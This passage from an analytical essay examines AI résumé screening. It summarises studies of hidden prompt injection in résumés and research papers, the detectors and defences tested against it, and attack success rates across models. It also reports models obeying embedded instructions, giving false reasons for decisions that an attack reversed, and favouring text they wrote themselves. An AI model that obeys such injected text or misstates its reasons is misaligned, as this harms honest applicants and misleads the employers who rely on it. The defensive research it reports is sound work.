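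The hybrid detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the visual detector takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. Running the whole collection would cost $20 with the hybrid detector and $2,680 with the visual one, so Zhang and colleagues used the hybrid detector to measure prevalence.

They call the resulting figure of 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some manipulation, but the hand checks don't establish that it is one. In the sample, the hybrid detector raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 manipulations that the visual detector caught, so its total was too high unless both detectors missed enough others to make up the difference. They may well have. If 3% of the résumés that neither detector flagged contained manipulation, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. That 3% would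 be about 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors found together, so the true rate could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did much worse. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained manipulation. PromptArmor caught 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard caught 5, and about half of their flags were false alarms. DataSentinel caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 honest résumés. PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for wording typical of commands, but a hidden list of programming tools is worded like any other and can be recognized only because it is invisible.

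A check for hidden text doesn't depend on what the text says, so it works against both data injection and concealed instructions. It doesn't catch instructions in plain view, so engineers also have to stop the model from obeying the applicant's text.

### Keeping the applicant's text out of the instructions

ResumeShield, Barach's open-source defence, has four stages. It removes text that a browser would not display, converts disguised characters into ordinary ones, deletes phrases that look like instructions, and puts markers around the remaining text. The employer's part of the prompt tells the model never to follow instructions found between the markers. ResumeShield also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't end the marked section early.

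Barach calls the last stage "channel separation". It is meant to work whatever the text says, whereas a filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, so an attacker can get past the filter by rephrasing.

His benchmark has 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contain an instruction to the screener. The instructions appear in nine ways, most of them concealed. Half use well-known wording, and the other half imitate an adaptive attacker who has read the filter's list of phrases and avoids them. An attack succeeds if the screener obeys it, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same résumé without the instruction, or if the verdict improves to the most favourable one.

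| Defence | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting instruction-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Markers alone | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

Barach ran this test on a simulated screener instead of a language model. The screener is a short program that follows instructions outside the markers and ignores those inside, so the zero for the markers follows directly from its rule. Barach acknowledges this and expects the markers to work only partly on real models, but he argues that separation should still beat filtering. That ranking also depends on the program's rule, though. If a real model followed one in five of the instructions between the markers, the markers alone would let through more attacks than the three filters did here.

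The benchmark is more informative about detection, which doesn't depend on the simulated screener. ResumeShield flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated documents and none of the 32 clean ones. The four it missed contained reworded instructions in visible text. Barach concludes that attackers can avoid the phrase filter by rewording their instructions and the concealment checks by leaving the text visible, but that a visible instruction to the screener is evidence against them.

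This deters applicants only if someone opens the file, so it does not work when the employer acts on the ranking alone. The benchmark also leaves out PDFs, the format hireEZ's applicants used to hide their text. Barach wrote both the attacks and the defence.

### Attacks on real models

Mu and colleagues tested real models on pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job postings. The model rated each candidate a strong match, a potential match or no match, and an attack counted as a success if it raised that rating. They tried four kinds of hidden text: a direct instruction, a list of keywords from the job posting, an invented job, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They tested each kind at four places in the profile. The table gives success rates for some of the models with no defence, averaged over the four places.

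| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning effort | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate work a model does before it answers. It affected GPT-5 mini's vulnerability to manipulation more than the kind of attack did, though it made little difference for GPT-OSS-120B. An employer with thousands of résumés to screen has a reason to choose low effort because it is cheaper, but that setting makes GPT-5 mini more vulnerable.

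For most models, the false notice worked best and keywords worked worst. The notice tampers with the employer's criteria and adds no information about the candidate, so it fits the security view well. Keywords succeeded less than a quarter of the time against most of these models, though they are the most common hidden text in the hireEZ data. But these models process the whole profile, and keywords may work better on systems that sort it into fields first.

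The attacks also helped candidates who were plainly unsuitable. Three annotators with hiring experience all agreed that 19 candidates did not match the job. The models rejected these candidates 94.7% of the time without an attack, but only 57.6% of the time under attack.

Mu and colleagues tried two defences. One added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat. The other retrained a model on general conversations with an unrelated instruction inserted in each, so that it learned to point out the inserted instruction and not follow it. The extra sentence lowered the average success rate of attacks by 10.1 percentage points, the retraining by 15.4, and the two together by 26.3. With both defences, the false notice still worked 41% of the time, down from 81% with no defence.

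The extra sentence telling the model to look for cheating may work less well on real résumés. The hidden passages in this benchmark included formatting code and labels that marked skills or experience as hidden. Text extracted from a PDF usually has no such signs, so the model would have fewer clues.

Roy and colleagues tested four newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. They placed instructions at the top, middle or end of a résumé. Some instructions demanded a favourable decision, some claimed that a manager had authorised an exception, and some asked the screener to accept weaker evidence than the rules required. The researchers compared an unprotected prompt with one that warned the model to treat the résumé only as evidence. They also tested the warning combined with boundary markers, a symbol in place of every space in the résumé, or an encoded copy of the text.

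According to the paper's introduction, separating the résumé from the instructions cut compliance with embedded requests from about 96% to below 6%. In the detailed results, the effect varied by model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every attack. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied much less often once the symbols replaced the spaces, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying embedded instructions even then.

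The same study tested requests from inside the company. When a user without permission asked the screener to drop a requirement and shortlist a candidate, the models complied 65% of the time. Rules about who may change what reduced compliance to 6%, and marking the user's text reduced it to about 1%. With both measures in place, three of the four models still carried out every request from an authorised user, whereas refusing all such requests would have blocked legitimate exceptions.

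Roy and colleagues found errors in the model's stated reasons in all 93 cases they examined where an attack reversed its decision, but in only 8 of 2,098 cases where the decision held. A typical error was a claim that the candidate met a requirement when the résumé showed otherwise. An employer who compares the reasons with the résumé therefore has another chance to catch an attack that changed the decision.

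The success rates in these studies are a poor guide to current models. Most of the models Mu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Neil Gong, who co-wrote the hireEZ study, told Kingery that a few years ago such attacks "would have been completely effective". The differences between models are more likely to last, since they appear among the newer ones too. An employer can't assume that a defence tested on one model will protect another.

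Both studies also used fixed sets of attacks, but an applicant who could try many versions against the same model might find one that works. Both tested one manipulated résumé at a time, whereas Baxi and colleagues also let several applicants inject text at once.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Scientific peer review has had a similar problem. In 2025 readers discovered that some authors had hidden instructions in their papers for language models that reviewers might use. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of what the model should praise.

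These instructions may have achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which a language model reviewed a paper containing one of the hidden instructions and ignored the part that told it not to mention weaknesses. The review was very favourable, but so was the one the model wrote without the instruction. Counting hidden instructions in papers or résumés therefore shows how many people try to manipulate a model, not how many succeed.

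Organisers have nevertheless begun to punish the attempt. The machine-learning conference ICLR classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Some recruiters automatically reject applicants they catch using them, according to beSpacific's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It*, a summary of a New York Times report. A scientist who hides a command in a paper presumably knows it is there, but an applicant may not know that a downloaded résumé template contains one.

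### What false alarms cost

Tianlong Chen, another of the study's authors, told Kingery that some of the people hireEZ's detector flagged may have used a template that already contained hidden text. The detector's precision doesn't account for this. The researchers confirmed a flag if the text was invisible and looked like an attempt to influence screening, regardless of who put it there, so an applicant who unknowingly used such a template counts as a correct detection.

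Even by that standard, about one flag in seven was wrong. The usual causes were decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers and footers. Only about 0.18% of honest applicants were wrongly flagged. But Greenhouse reviews 300 million résumés a year, according to Entrepreneur, and at that volume the same error rate would produce more than half a million false alarms.

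False alarms may affect some applicants more than others. Barach points out that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant has access to. *PhantomLint* (2025) tested a detector that compares the drawn page with the extracted text, and it raised only three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers. Two occurred because the software that reads the page image had trouble with letters from outside the English alphabet, which also appear in many applicants' names. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes a check for fonts that could make the extracted text differ from the visible text. The researchers inspected 30 of its high-confidence warnings by hand, and all were harmless. Most came from typesetting software that many academics use, and some presumably use it for their CVs.

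Making the screener itself check for cheating harms honest applicants far more. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the undefended model accepted 46.2% of honest candidates as strong or potential matches. The extra sentence in the prompt reduced this to 33.7%, and retraining reduced it to 35.9%. Both defences together reduced it to 26.8%, a fall of about two-fifths. Some of the honest candidates rejected as a result may form blocking pairs with the employer that neither side discovers.

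An employer can avoid much of this harm by removing hidden text without punishing anyone for it. Barach recommends extracting only what appears on the page and sending flagged documents to a person, with the evidence attached. If software deletes an invisible list of skills before the screener reads the résumé, the list has no effect, whoever wrote it. An honest applicant with a decorative watermark loses only the watermark. This approach gives up deterrence because applicants risk nothing by hiding text, but they also have no reason to hide it if the trick never works.

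Removing hidden text requires correctly deciding what a person can see. A mistake can delete a real qualification written in pale grey type, and the applicant may never learn why her score was low. An employer could reduce this risk by showing applicants the extracted text before they submit it.

### What a perfect defence would leave

A screener that reads only the visible text and never follows instructions from the applicant would be a real improvement. Any applicant can use the same hidden instruction for any job, but visible claims have to fit the rest of the résumé, and an interviewer can ask about them.

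Stopping the attacks would restore the screener's original judgment, but that judgment may be poor. Mu and colleagues gave the same 463 pairs of candidates and jobs to three models without any attack. One model accepted 80.3% of the candidates, another accepted 19.9%, and all three agreed on only a fifth of the pairs. People with hiring experience also often disagreed, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the variation.

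Roy and colleagues found problems that are harder to excuse. They wrote 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, changing only the qualifications, and compared six ways of asking for a judgment: shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. When they removed three required qualifications, every model's scores from 0 to 100 fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But when asked to shortlist or reject, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker résumé less often for only two jobs, and MiniMax-M3 for only five.

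All four models also favoured the résumé they read second. Two of them chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when her résumé came first. An applicant could therefore lose her place to a weaker rival even if nobody had cheated and the model had followed only the employer's instructions.

Evidence is also harder to separate from instruction than the security view implies. One of the attacks in Roy and colleagues' study was a request that the screener accept related experience in place of a mandatory qualification. A candidate might honestly make much the same case in a cover letter by arguing that her work in a neighbouring field has prepared her for the job. A screener that disregarded such arguments would be harder to manipulate but would miss some good applicants. Roy and colleagues themselves call for tests of whether security controls change how a model interprets legitimate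 evidence.

A perfect defence would also not stop rewriting or visible lies. In the market of a, b and c, applicant c could still write in ordinary black type that she led a project she only assisted on, and she would get the place at X if the screener believed her and ranked her first. X would have to check the claim with someone who worked on the project, which a security control can't do.

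## The case for treating manipulation as a loss of information

Even if every screener read only visible text and ignored any instructions in it, an applicant could have a language model tailor her application to each job advertisement in a few seconds. Economists who study hiring see this as a serious loss of information. A careful, specific letter used to take time, and people who were good at the job tended to find it easier to write, so the letter was evidence of ability apart from what it said. A letter written by a model doesn't provide that evidence. The screener then ranks applicants by differences in style or by chance, although nobody has lied or hidden anything.

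On this view, hidden text, which is mostly data injection, is only one way of making a good impression at no cost.

### Why effort can reveal ability

In Michael Spence's standard model of signalling, published in 1973, an act that takes money or effort can reveal ability even if it is useless to the employer, provided that able people need less of either to do it.

Suppose an employer has ten interview places and twenty applicants, ten of them able. Each applicant would work for up to an hour to get an interview. An able applicant can write a tailored letter in 30 minutes because she quickly sees what the job involves, while a less able one needs 90 minutes. The employer interviews whoever sends a tailored letter, so only the able applicants find it worth writing one. They get all ten interviews, so the employer is right to trust tailored letters.

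Then applicants gain access to a language model that can write a tailored letter in one minute. All twenty send one, so the employer has to choose among them at random. On average, only five of the ten interviews go to able applicants.

A tool that only made writing faster would do less lasting damage than a model that does all the work. If the tool cut the times to 5 and 15 minutes, everyone would send a tailored letter, but the employer could ask for six times as much writing and restore the old times of 30 and 90 minutes. Asking for more doesn't help when the model does all the work. Thirty letters would take able and less able applicants the same thirty minutes, and the employer can tell them apart by effort only if their times differ.

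### What tailoring was worth on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this mechanism on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price, or bid. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

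Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concern the particular job, such as whether the freelancer has read the details and understood the goal, and these count double. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English. A proposal that nearly copies another by the same freelancer scores zero for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

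In that period, a score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, a large effect given that the standard deviation of bids was about $66. The same freelancer scored higher when she spent longer on a proposal. Among those hired, freelancers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, and about two-fifths of that link disappeared when Galdin and Silbert controlled for effort. Employers apparently valued tailored proposals as evidence of effort, which predicted good work.

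In the data from late March 2024 onwards, one standard deviation in the score was worth only $14.85. The score no longer predicted a five-star rating, although effort still did. Proposals from the platform's AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Users of the tool who spent longer on a proposal scored lower.

Proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer indicated who would do good work. A screener that rewards tailoring would therefore still give applicants a wide range of scores, and an employer looking at those scores would see no sign of a problem.

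### A simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how losing the signal would change who gets hired. They built a model of the market in which each freelancer has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a bid and an amount of effort. For a freelancer of ability a, writing a proposal with effort e costs

e² / (2 exp(a)).

Doubling the effort quadruples the cost, while one more unit of ability cuts the cost of the same effort by almost two-thirds.

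The data don't include a measure of ability, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it from behaviour. If a freelancer puts in more effort than most people would for the same improvement in their chances, effort must be easier for her, which in the model means she is more able. The correlation between estimated ability and the tailoring score is 0.55. Reputation, country and time of application together explain only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

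They then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing and employers judge ability only from those background characteristics. Employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers can't easily make up for this by bidding less, because they tend to have higher costs. The hiring rate falls most, by 24%, for workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost.

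These percentages come from a counterfactual, not from changes observed after ChatGPT. The counterfactual was estimated on data from before language models, and in it proposals lose all their value as signals and nothing replaces them. In the 2024 market, employers still gave tailoring some weight. The estimates also depend on the assumption that effort is easier for more able people. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports this assumption, but only for people who were hired.

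The simulated losses are also unevenly spread. Freelancers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market. Employers gain slightly, because the average winning bid falls by about 5%, which more than makes up for the weaker hires. An employer that pays a fixed salary wouldn't get this discount, so the same loss of information would probably hurt it more.

### When a tool writes the letter

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a real change on the same platform. In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter for a job post. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues had 5.5 million letters from January to September 2023, and measured how tailored each letter was by the keywords it shared with the post. They compared members who had the button with members who didn't, before and after its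 launch.

Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.4 standard deviations. It also raised applicants' chance of hearing from an employer by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. This estimate is imprecise, however, and the effect faded after two months. Freelancers who had written the least tailored letters improved most.

Although the tool wrote only 17% of the letters, the link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 51% across the whole market, and the link between tailoring and a job offer weakened by 79%. The results were similar when Cui and colleagues accounted for the release of GPT-4, which came out a month before the tool.

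A minority of users can have this effect because employers who can't tell who used the tool will discount every good letter. Cui and colleagues simulate this with a simple model in which half the applicants have a tool that adds one point to the quality of a letter. Before the tool existed, an employer who read a letter one point above average would estimate its writer's ability at half a point above average. Afterwards, by their formula, the estimate for the same letter is only about 0.2 points above average. If the writer had used the tool, her letter would have been two points above average and the estimate about 0.7. A person who still writes her own letters therefore looks less able than before.

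Employers on the platform seem to have coped. Review scores became about 5% more predictive of who was contacted, and the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and completed work did not change. This is some evidence against the view that information was lost, but those shares could also have stayed the same if employers hired less able freelancers who did the work less well.

In an experiment by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (*Labor Market Signals*), 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters in spring 2024 for entry-level jobs at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. The weaker applicants gained most, so the letters became harder to tell apart.

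The better letters didn't bring more interviews. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, but ChatGPT mainly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion. It reduced grammatical errors by 39% but introduced longer words, and recruiters didn't find the letters clearer. With 137 applicants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on interviews. The students used GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and later models may write about motivation more convincingly.

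Abbas Nejad and colleagues then asked 401 recruiters to judge some of the letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at telling from the text who had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them, the recruiters rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more willing to invite the writers.

People read the applications in these studies, and on Freelancer.com they gave tailoring less weight as it became less informative. A language model screener doesn't learn from disappointing hires on its own, so it will keep giving tailored applications higher scores until someone compares its scores with how well the hires worked out and changes the criteria.

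### Models that prefer their own writing

A screening model may also favor text because it resembles the model's own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* with 2,245 real résumés from before language models were common. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest, limited to a typical human length. They then showed the same model only the two summaries, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

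Xu and colleagues report self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the human one. This gap was more than 90 points for six of the nine models. Part of it may be deserved, since a model might write better summaries. When the researchers adjusted for length, tone, word choice and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the gap for these six models was still 67 to 82 points. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. The smallest model showed no preference for its own text.

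Statistical adjustment can miss aspects of quality, so Xu and colleagues also had people judge some of the pairs without knowing who wrote each summary. The three models in this test still chose their own summaries in cases where people preferred the human-written one.

A model that prefers its own text to human text might just prefer machine-written text in general. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were mixed. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's by 18 points, and LLaMA 3.3 had little preference. With human judgments as the measure of quality, no model significantly favoured its own text over another model's. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using any capable model, and less from using the same model as the employer.

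Research outside hiring also suggests caution about the term. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much apparent self-preference arises because the judge is unsure which answer is better. Self-preference on a set of mathematics problems fell by 99% on average when measured against a baseline that accounts for the judge's capability. On a broad multiple-choice test, though, seven of eleven models still significantly preferred their own answers.

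Xu and colleagues also tested rewriting, which is closer to what most applicants do. They asked each model to improve the wording of the existing summary without changing the candidate's experience or qualifications. The adjusted gap for the same six models was 47 to 69 points, so wording alone decided most of the choices.

They then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared once with her own summary and once with one written by the screener. The screener picked four of the ten résumés. An unbiased screener would pick two of each kind on average, but the machine-written résumés' share of the shortlist exceeded the human-written share by 23 to 60 percentage points. Machine-written résumés therefore took about two and a half of the four places at the low end and more than three at the high end. The gap was largest in sales and accounting.

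Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the gap. So did taking a majority vote among the screener and two small models with little self-preference.

| Screener | Adjusted gap | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

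A smaller gap under the vote doesn't show that the panel is better at finding good candidates. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have halved the gap, because the tosses would outvote the screener a quarter of the time, whichever summary it chose.

### How much style matters beside a CV

If a model has to choose between two descriptions of the same person, even a slight preference for one style can decide the outcome. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of style with the effect of the CV.

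Eleven models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored every candidate from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. When the models saw only the letters, they gave those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points more than average and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points less. When they also saw the CVs, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. When they saw only the CVs, the candidates whose CVs fitted the job best scored 2.25 points higher than the rest.

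Self-preference was also small compared with this difference. With both documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, the most of any model, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters almost no extra points.

Small differences still matter near a cutoff. For each job, Pagan and colleagues used one model to write letters for the 25 candidates with the best CV scores and another for the other 25. In the worst pairing, the difference between the models pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. But a similar number, about two, dropped out even when one model wrote every letter, which Pagan and colleagues attribute to noise in the scoring.

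The models favoured letters most for their similarity to the job advertisement, which counted nearly three times as much as readability, the next most important feature. A language model can produce this similarity in seconds, and on Freelancer.com it had stopped predicting good work. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features like these explained almost all of the preference for particular writers, so the models were probably not responding to some hidden signature.

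Models can also reward opinions that have nothing to do with the job. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that screeners favoured applicants who expressed trust in AI over equally qualified ones who didn't. Better prompts reduced this bias, but some overcorrected and made the screener favour sceptics. By contrast, Roy and colleagues found no overall difference in scores when they put 80 different names on the same résumés, although some combinations of model and job did show one.

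These results support part of the case. Style and chance affect screeners' decisions, but when screeners also have a CV, its contents matter far more. Pagan and colleagues' experiment included no letters written by people, so it can't show how an applicant who writes her own letter would do.

### Manipulation without a false statement

An applicant can exploit a screening model's preference for certain wording by choosing which model edits her résumé. In the market of a, b and c, employer X truly ranks a above b above c. Suppose the three applicants' qualifications are so similar that wording can decide the order. Applicants a and b write their own résumés, while c has X's screening model polish hers. Her résumé contains no false claims, hidden text or instructions to the model.

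If the screener now ranks c first, she gets the place at X, just as she would if she had hidden a command in the file. A perfect check for hidden text or embedded instructions would not flag her application.

She might not need to know which model X uses, since any capable model seems to provide most of the benefit. If she does know, she can have that model score twenty truthful drafts and send the one with the highest score. X learns nothing new about her from any of the drafts. The extra points come from her search for wording that the screener scores highly, and she can repeat the search for every job.

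Applicants don't all have the same tools. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the two models that run on an applicant's own computer did worst, and these are the ones available to people who can't pay for a subscription. If the screener rejects an applicant because she used a weaker model, she will probably blame her qualifications.

### What rewriting can add

Effort in writing is an imperfect measure of ability, and for many jobs it partly measures command of English. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment in 2021 in which some job-seekers on an online platform got software that mainly corrected their spelling and grammar. According to Cui and colleagues, these job-seekers did better in the job market, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied.

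Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing clarity from signalling. Better writing can make an applicant's real qualifications easier to see, or it can suggest qualities she may not have. Clarity had more room to improve in the 2021 experiment than in the Dutch one. Only a fifth of its participants came from English-speaking countries, and without help they made errors at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.8% for the Dutch students.

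An able programmer who writes poor English may have lost jobs to weaker programmers who write well. If so, she and an employer were a blocking pair, meaning each would have preferred the other to their actual match, and a rewriting tool can help them match. The same tool can correct one employer's ranking and distort another's, depending on whether the original writing obscured or reflected ability. On Freelancer.com the loss of information seems to have been greater, since tailoring stopped predicting good work. But the software in the 2021 experiment only corrected what people had written themselves, so they still had to make much of the effort.

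Machine-written letters may still show some of the applicant's effort. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI tool's drafts within a minute. When the same freelancer spent three and a half minutes longer on a draft, her chance of an offer was higher by about half the average offer rate. She may have spent longer on jobs that already suited her, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

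Employers can also turn to evidence that takes more effort to produce, such as reviews, tests, references or a short paid trial. Spence's model predicts that they will, because less able applicants still find this evidence harder to obtain. But reviews put newcomers at a disadvantage. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never had a job on the platform, up from 71% before. School-leavers and college applicants are in a similar position. Newcomers can take tests and trials, but the employer has to pay for them, whereas a careful letter took the applicant's own time.

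Letters also carried information about whether an applicant wanted the job. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that language models change how candidates can show interest as well as quality. Galdin and Silbert think models could help applicants convey interest in markets where jobs are plentiful, because an applicant with several options gains by saying honestly which one she prefers. When many people compete for each job, they all have a reason to claim it is their favourite.

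Rewriting leaves an applicant's degrees, past employers and dates unchanged. An employer who chooses mainly by such facts loses little information when everyone's prose improves. The loss is greatest where applicants have similar credentials and the employer relied on the effort put into each application to tell them apart, as with small freelance jobs and first jobs after university.

### Where honest presentation ends

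Two nurses with the same experience could send a hospital identical paragraphs. One writes English badly and asked a language model to describe her work clearly. The other writes well, but knew which model the hospital uses and had it rewrite her paragraph until the score stopped rising. Most people would call the first honest presentation and the second at least an attempt at manipulation, but a rule based only on the text has to treat them alike.

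A ban on machine-written applications would not distinguish between the two nurses either, since both used a model. It would also be hard to enforce. The recruiters in the Dutch experiment did no better than chance, and Cui and colleagues describe the available detection software as unreliable. Asking applicants to declare their use of AI would give some credit to careful applicants who write without it, but others could lie without penalty.

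Manipulation can be distinguished from honest presentation more clearly by whether an applicant's claims are true, but a screener can't determine that from the text alone, because "Led a team of six" reads the same whether or not there was a team.

The employer can instead examine the screener. If two versions of a résumé contain the same facts but get different scores, the screener is responding to something other than the facts, and the employer can measure this without deciding which version is honest. The employer could also have a model rewrite every application before scoring, an idea that the two-ticket scheme develops. That would reduce the advantage of applicants with better tools but also erase whatever each applicant's own writing still revealed about them. An employer hiring a copywriter needs that information, and the surest way to get it is to have applicants write something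 under supervision.

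## The case for selection rules that leave little to gain

An employer often can't tell whether a well-written paragraph is honest, but it can decide how much the paragraph counts. Mechanism designers, who study decisions of this kind, assume every applicant will do whatever improves her chances, and they look for a rule that still selects well when she does. In their view, a screener that applicants can easily exploit, whether with hidden commands or truthful rewriting, is a badly designed selection rule.

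Applicants gain nothing by submitting a false preference list under applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. Economists and computer scientists have also proposed rules for judging applications, but these offer weaker guarantees, and most work only if manipulation takes the applicant some effort or money.

### A game between employer and applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that pupils with many books at home tend to do well. If the school starts to admit pupils on this basis, parents can buy books that nobody will read. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged change their features in this way to be accepted.

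Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the employer moves first. It publishes a rule f, where f(y) is 1 if it accepts an application with features y and −1 if it rejects it. An applicant whose true features are x then decides which features y to show. Changing x to y costs her c(x, y), and she chooses y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y).

An applicant's payoff is 1 if she is accepted and −1 if she is rejected, so acceptance is worth 2 more to her than rejection. If the rule already accepts her true features, she changes nothing. Otherwise she looks for the change that would get her accepted while reducing her payoff the least, and makes it if the reduction is less than 2. The employer wants to classify as many applicants as possible correctly, based on their true features.

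Suppose the features reduce to a single score, and each extra point costs an applicant k. If the employer accepts scores of T or more, everyone whose true score is above T − 2/k will get in. An employer that wants only applicants with a true score above Q should therefore set the threshold at

T = Q + 2/k.

Suppose an employer wants applicants whose true score is above 6, and applicants are willing to exaggerate by up to 2 points to be accepted. A threshold of 6 would let in everyone above 4, so the employer should set it at 8 to select the right people. An applicant at 6.5 would exaggerate by 1.5 points to reach it, but one at 5.5 would need 2.5 points, which is more than acceptance is worth. However, an applicant at 7 who refuses to exaggerate would lose a place she deserves.

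Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold of this kind is close to the best possible rule for a broad class of cost functions. Their algorithm takes past applicants whose true quality the employer knows, works out how each would respond to every possible threshold, and picks the threshold with the fewest errors. When each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change, the employer does no worse by weighting the features in proportion to those costs, so a feature that applicants can change at no cost gets no weight. For arbitrary cost functions, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

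They tested the algorithm on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It classified the tips better than a standard method once spammers adapted even slightly, including when the researchers had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to adapt. But the researchers calculated the spammers' adaptation from their model, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would respond.

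### Why language models don't fit the game

The game assumes that applicants know the rule, that changing their features takes effort or money, and that a change has a predictable effect. None of these assumptions holds when applicants use language models to write for a screener.

Employers rarely publish their screening rules. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) warns that an employer who hides its rule can go wrong by using methods designed for applicants who know the rule. But secrecy may not prevent much manipulation. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, one of them hiring. Without revealing the rule, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide her effort among features such as education, computer skills and self-reported coding experience. In most settings, this advice raised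 scores about as much as the theory predicts for people who respond to a published rule. In two settings GPT-5's advice raised scores more, which was possible because the theoretical applicants use only a rough approximation of the rule. Xie and colleagues didn't test real applicants, who may ignore advice.

The missing cost is a more serious problem. In the formula T = Q + 2/k, the threshold T has to rise as k, the cost of gaining a point through manipulation, falls. If k is 0.1 instead of 1, the employer has to set the threshold 20 points above Q instead of 2, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. If points are free, everyone can reach any score that a rewrite can produce, and the score no longer separates applicants.

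Applicants also differ in how much they must spend to raise their scores. With the threshold at 8, an applicant who spends 1 per point needs a true score above 6, but one who spends 0.5 needs only a true score above 4. No single threshold is right for both, and the employer can't see how much each must spend.

### The two-ticket scheme

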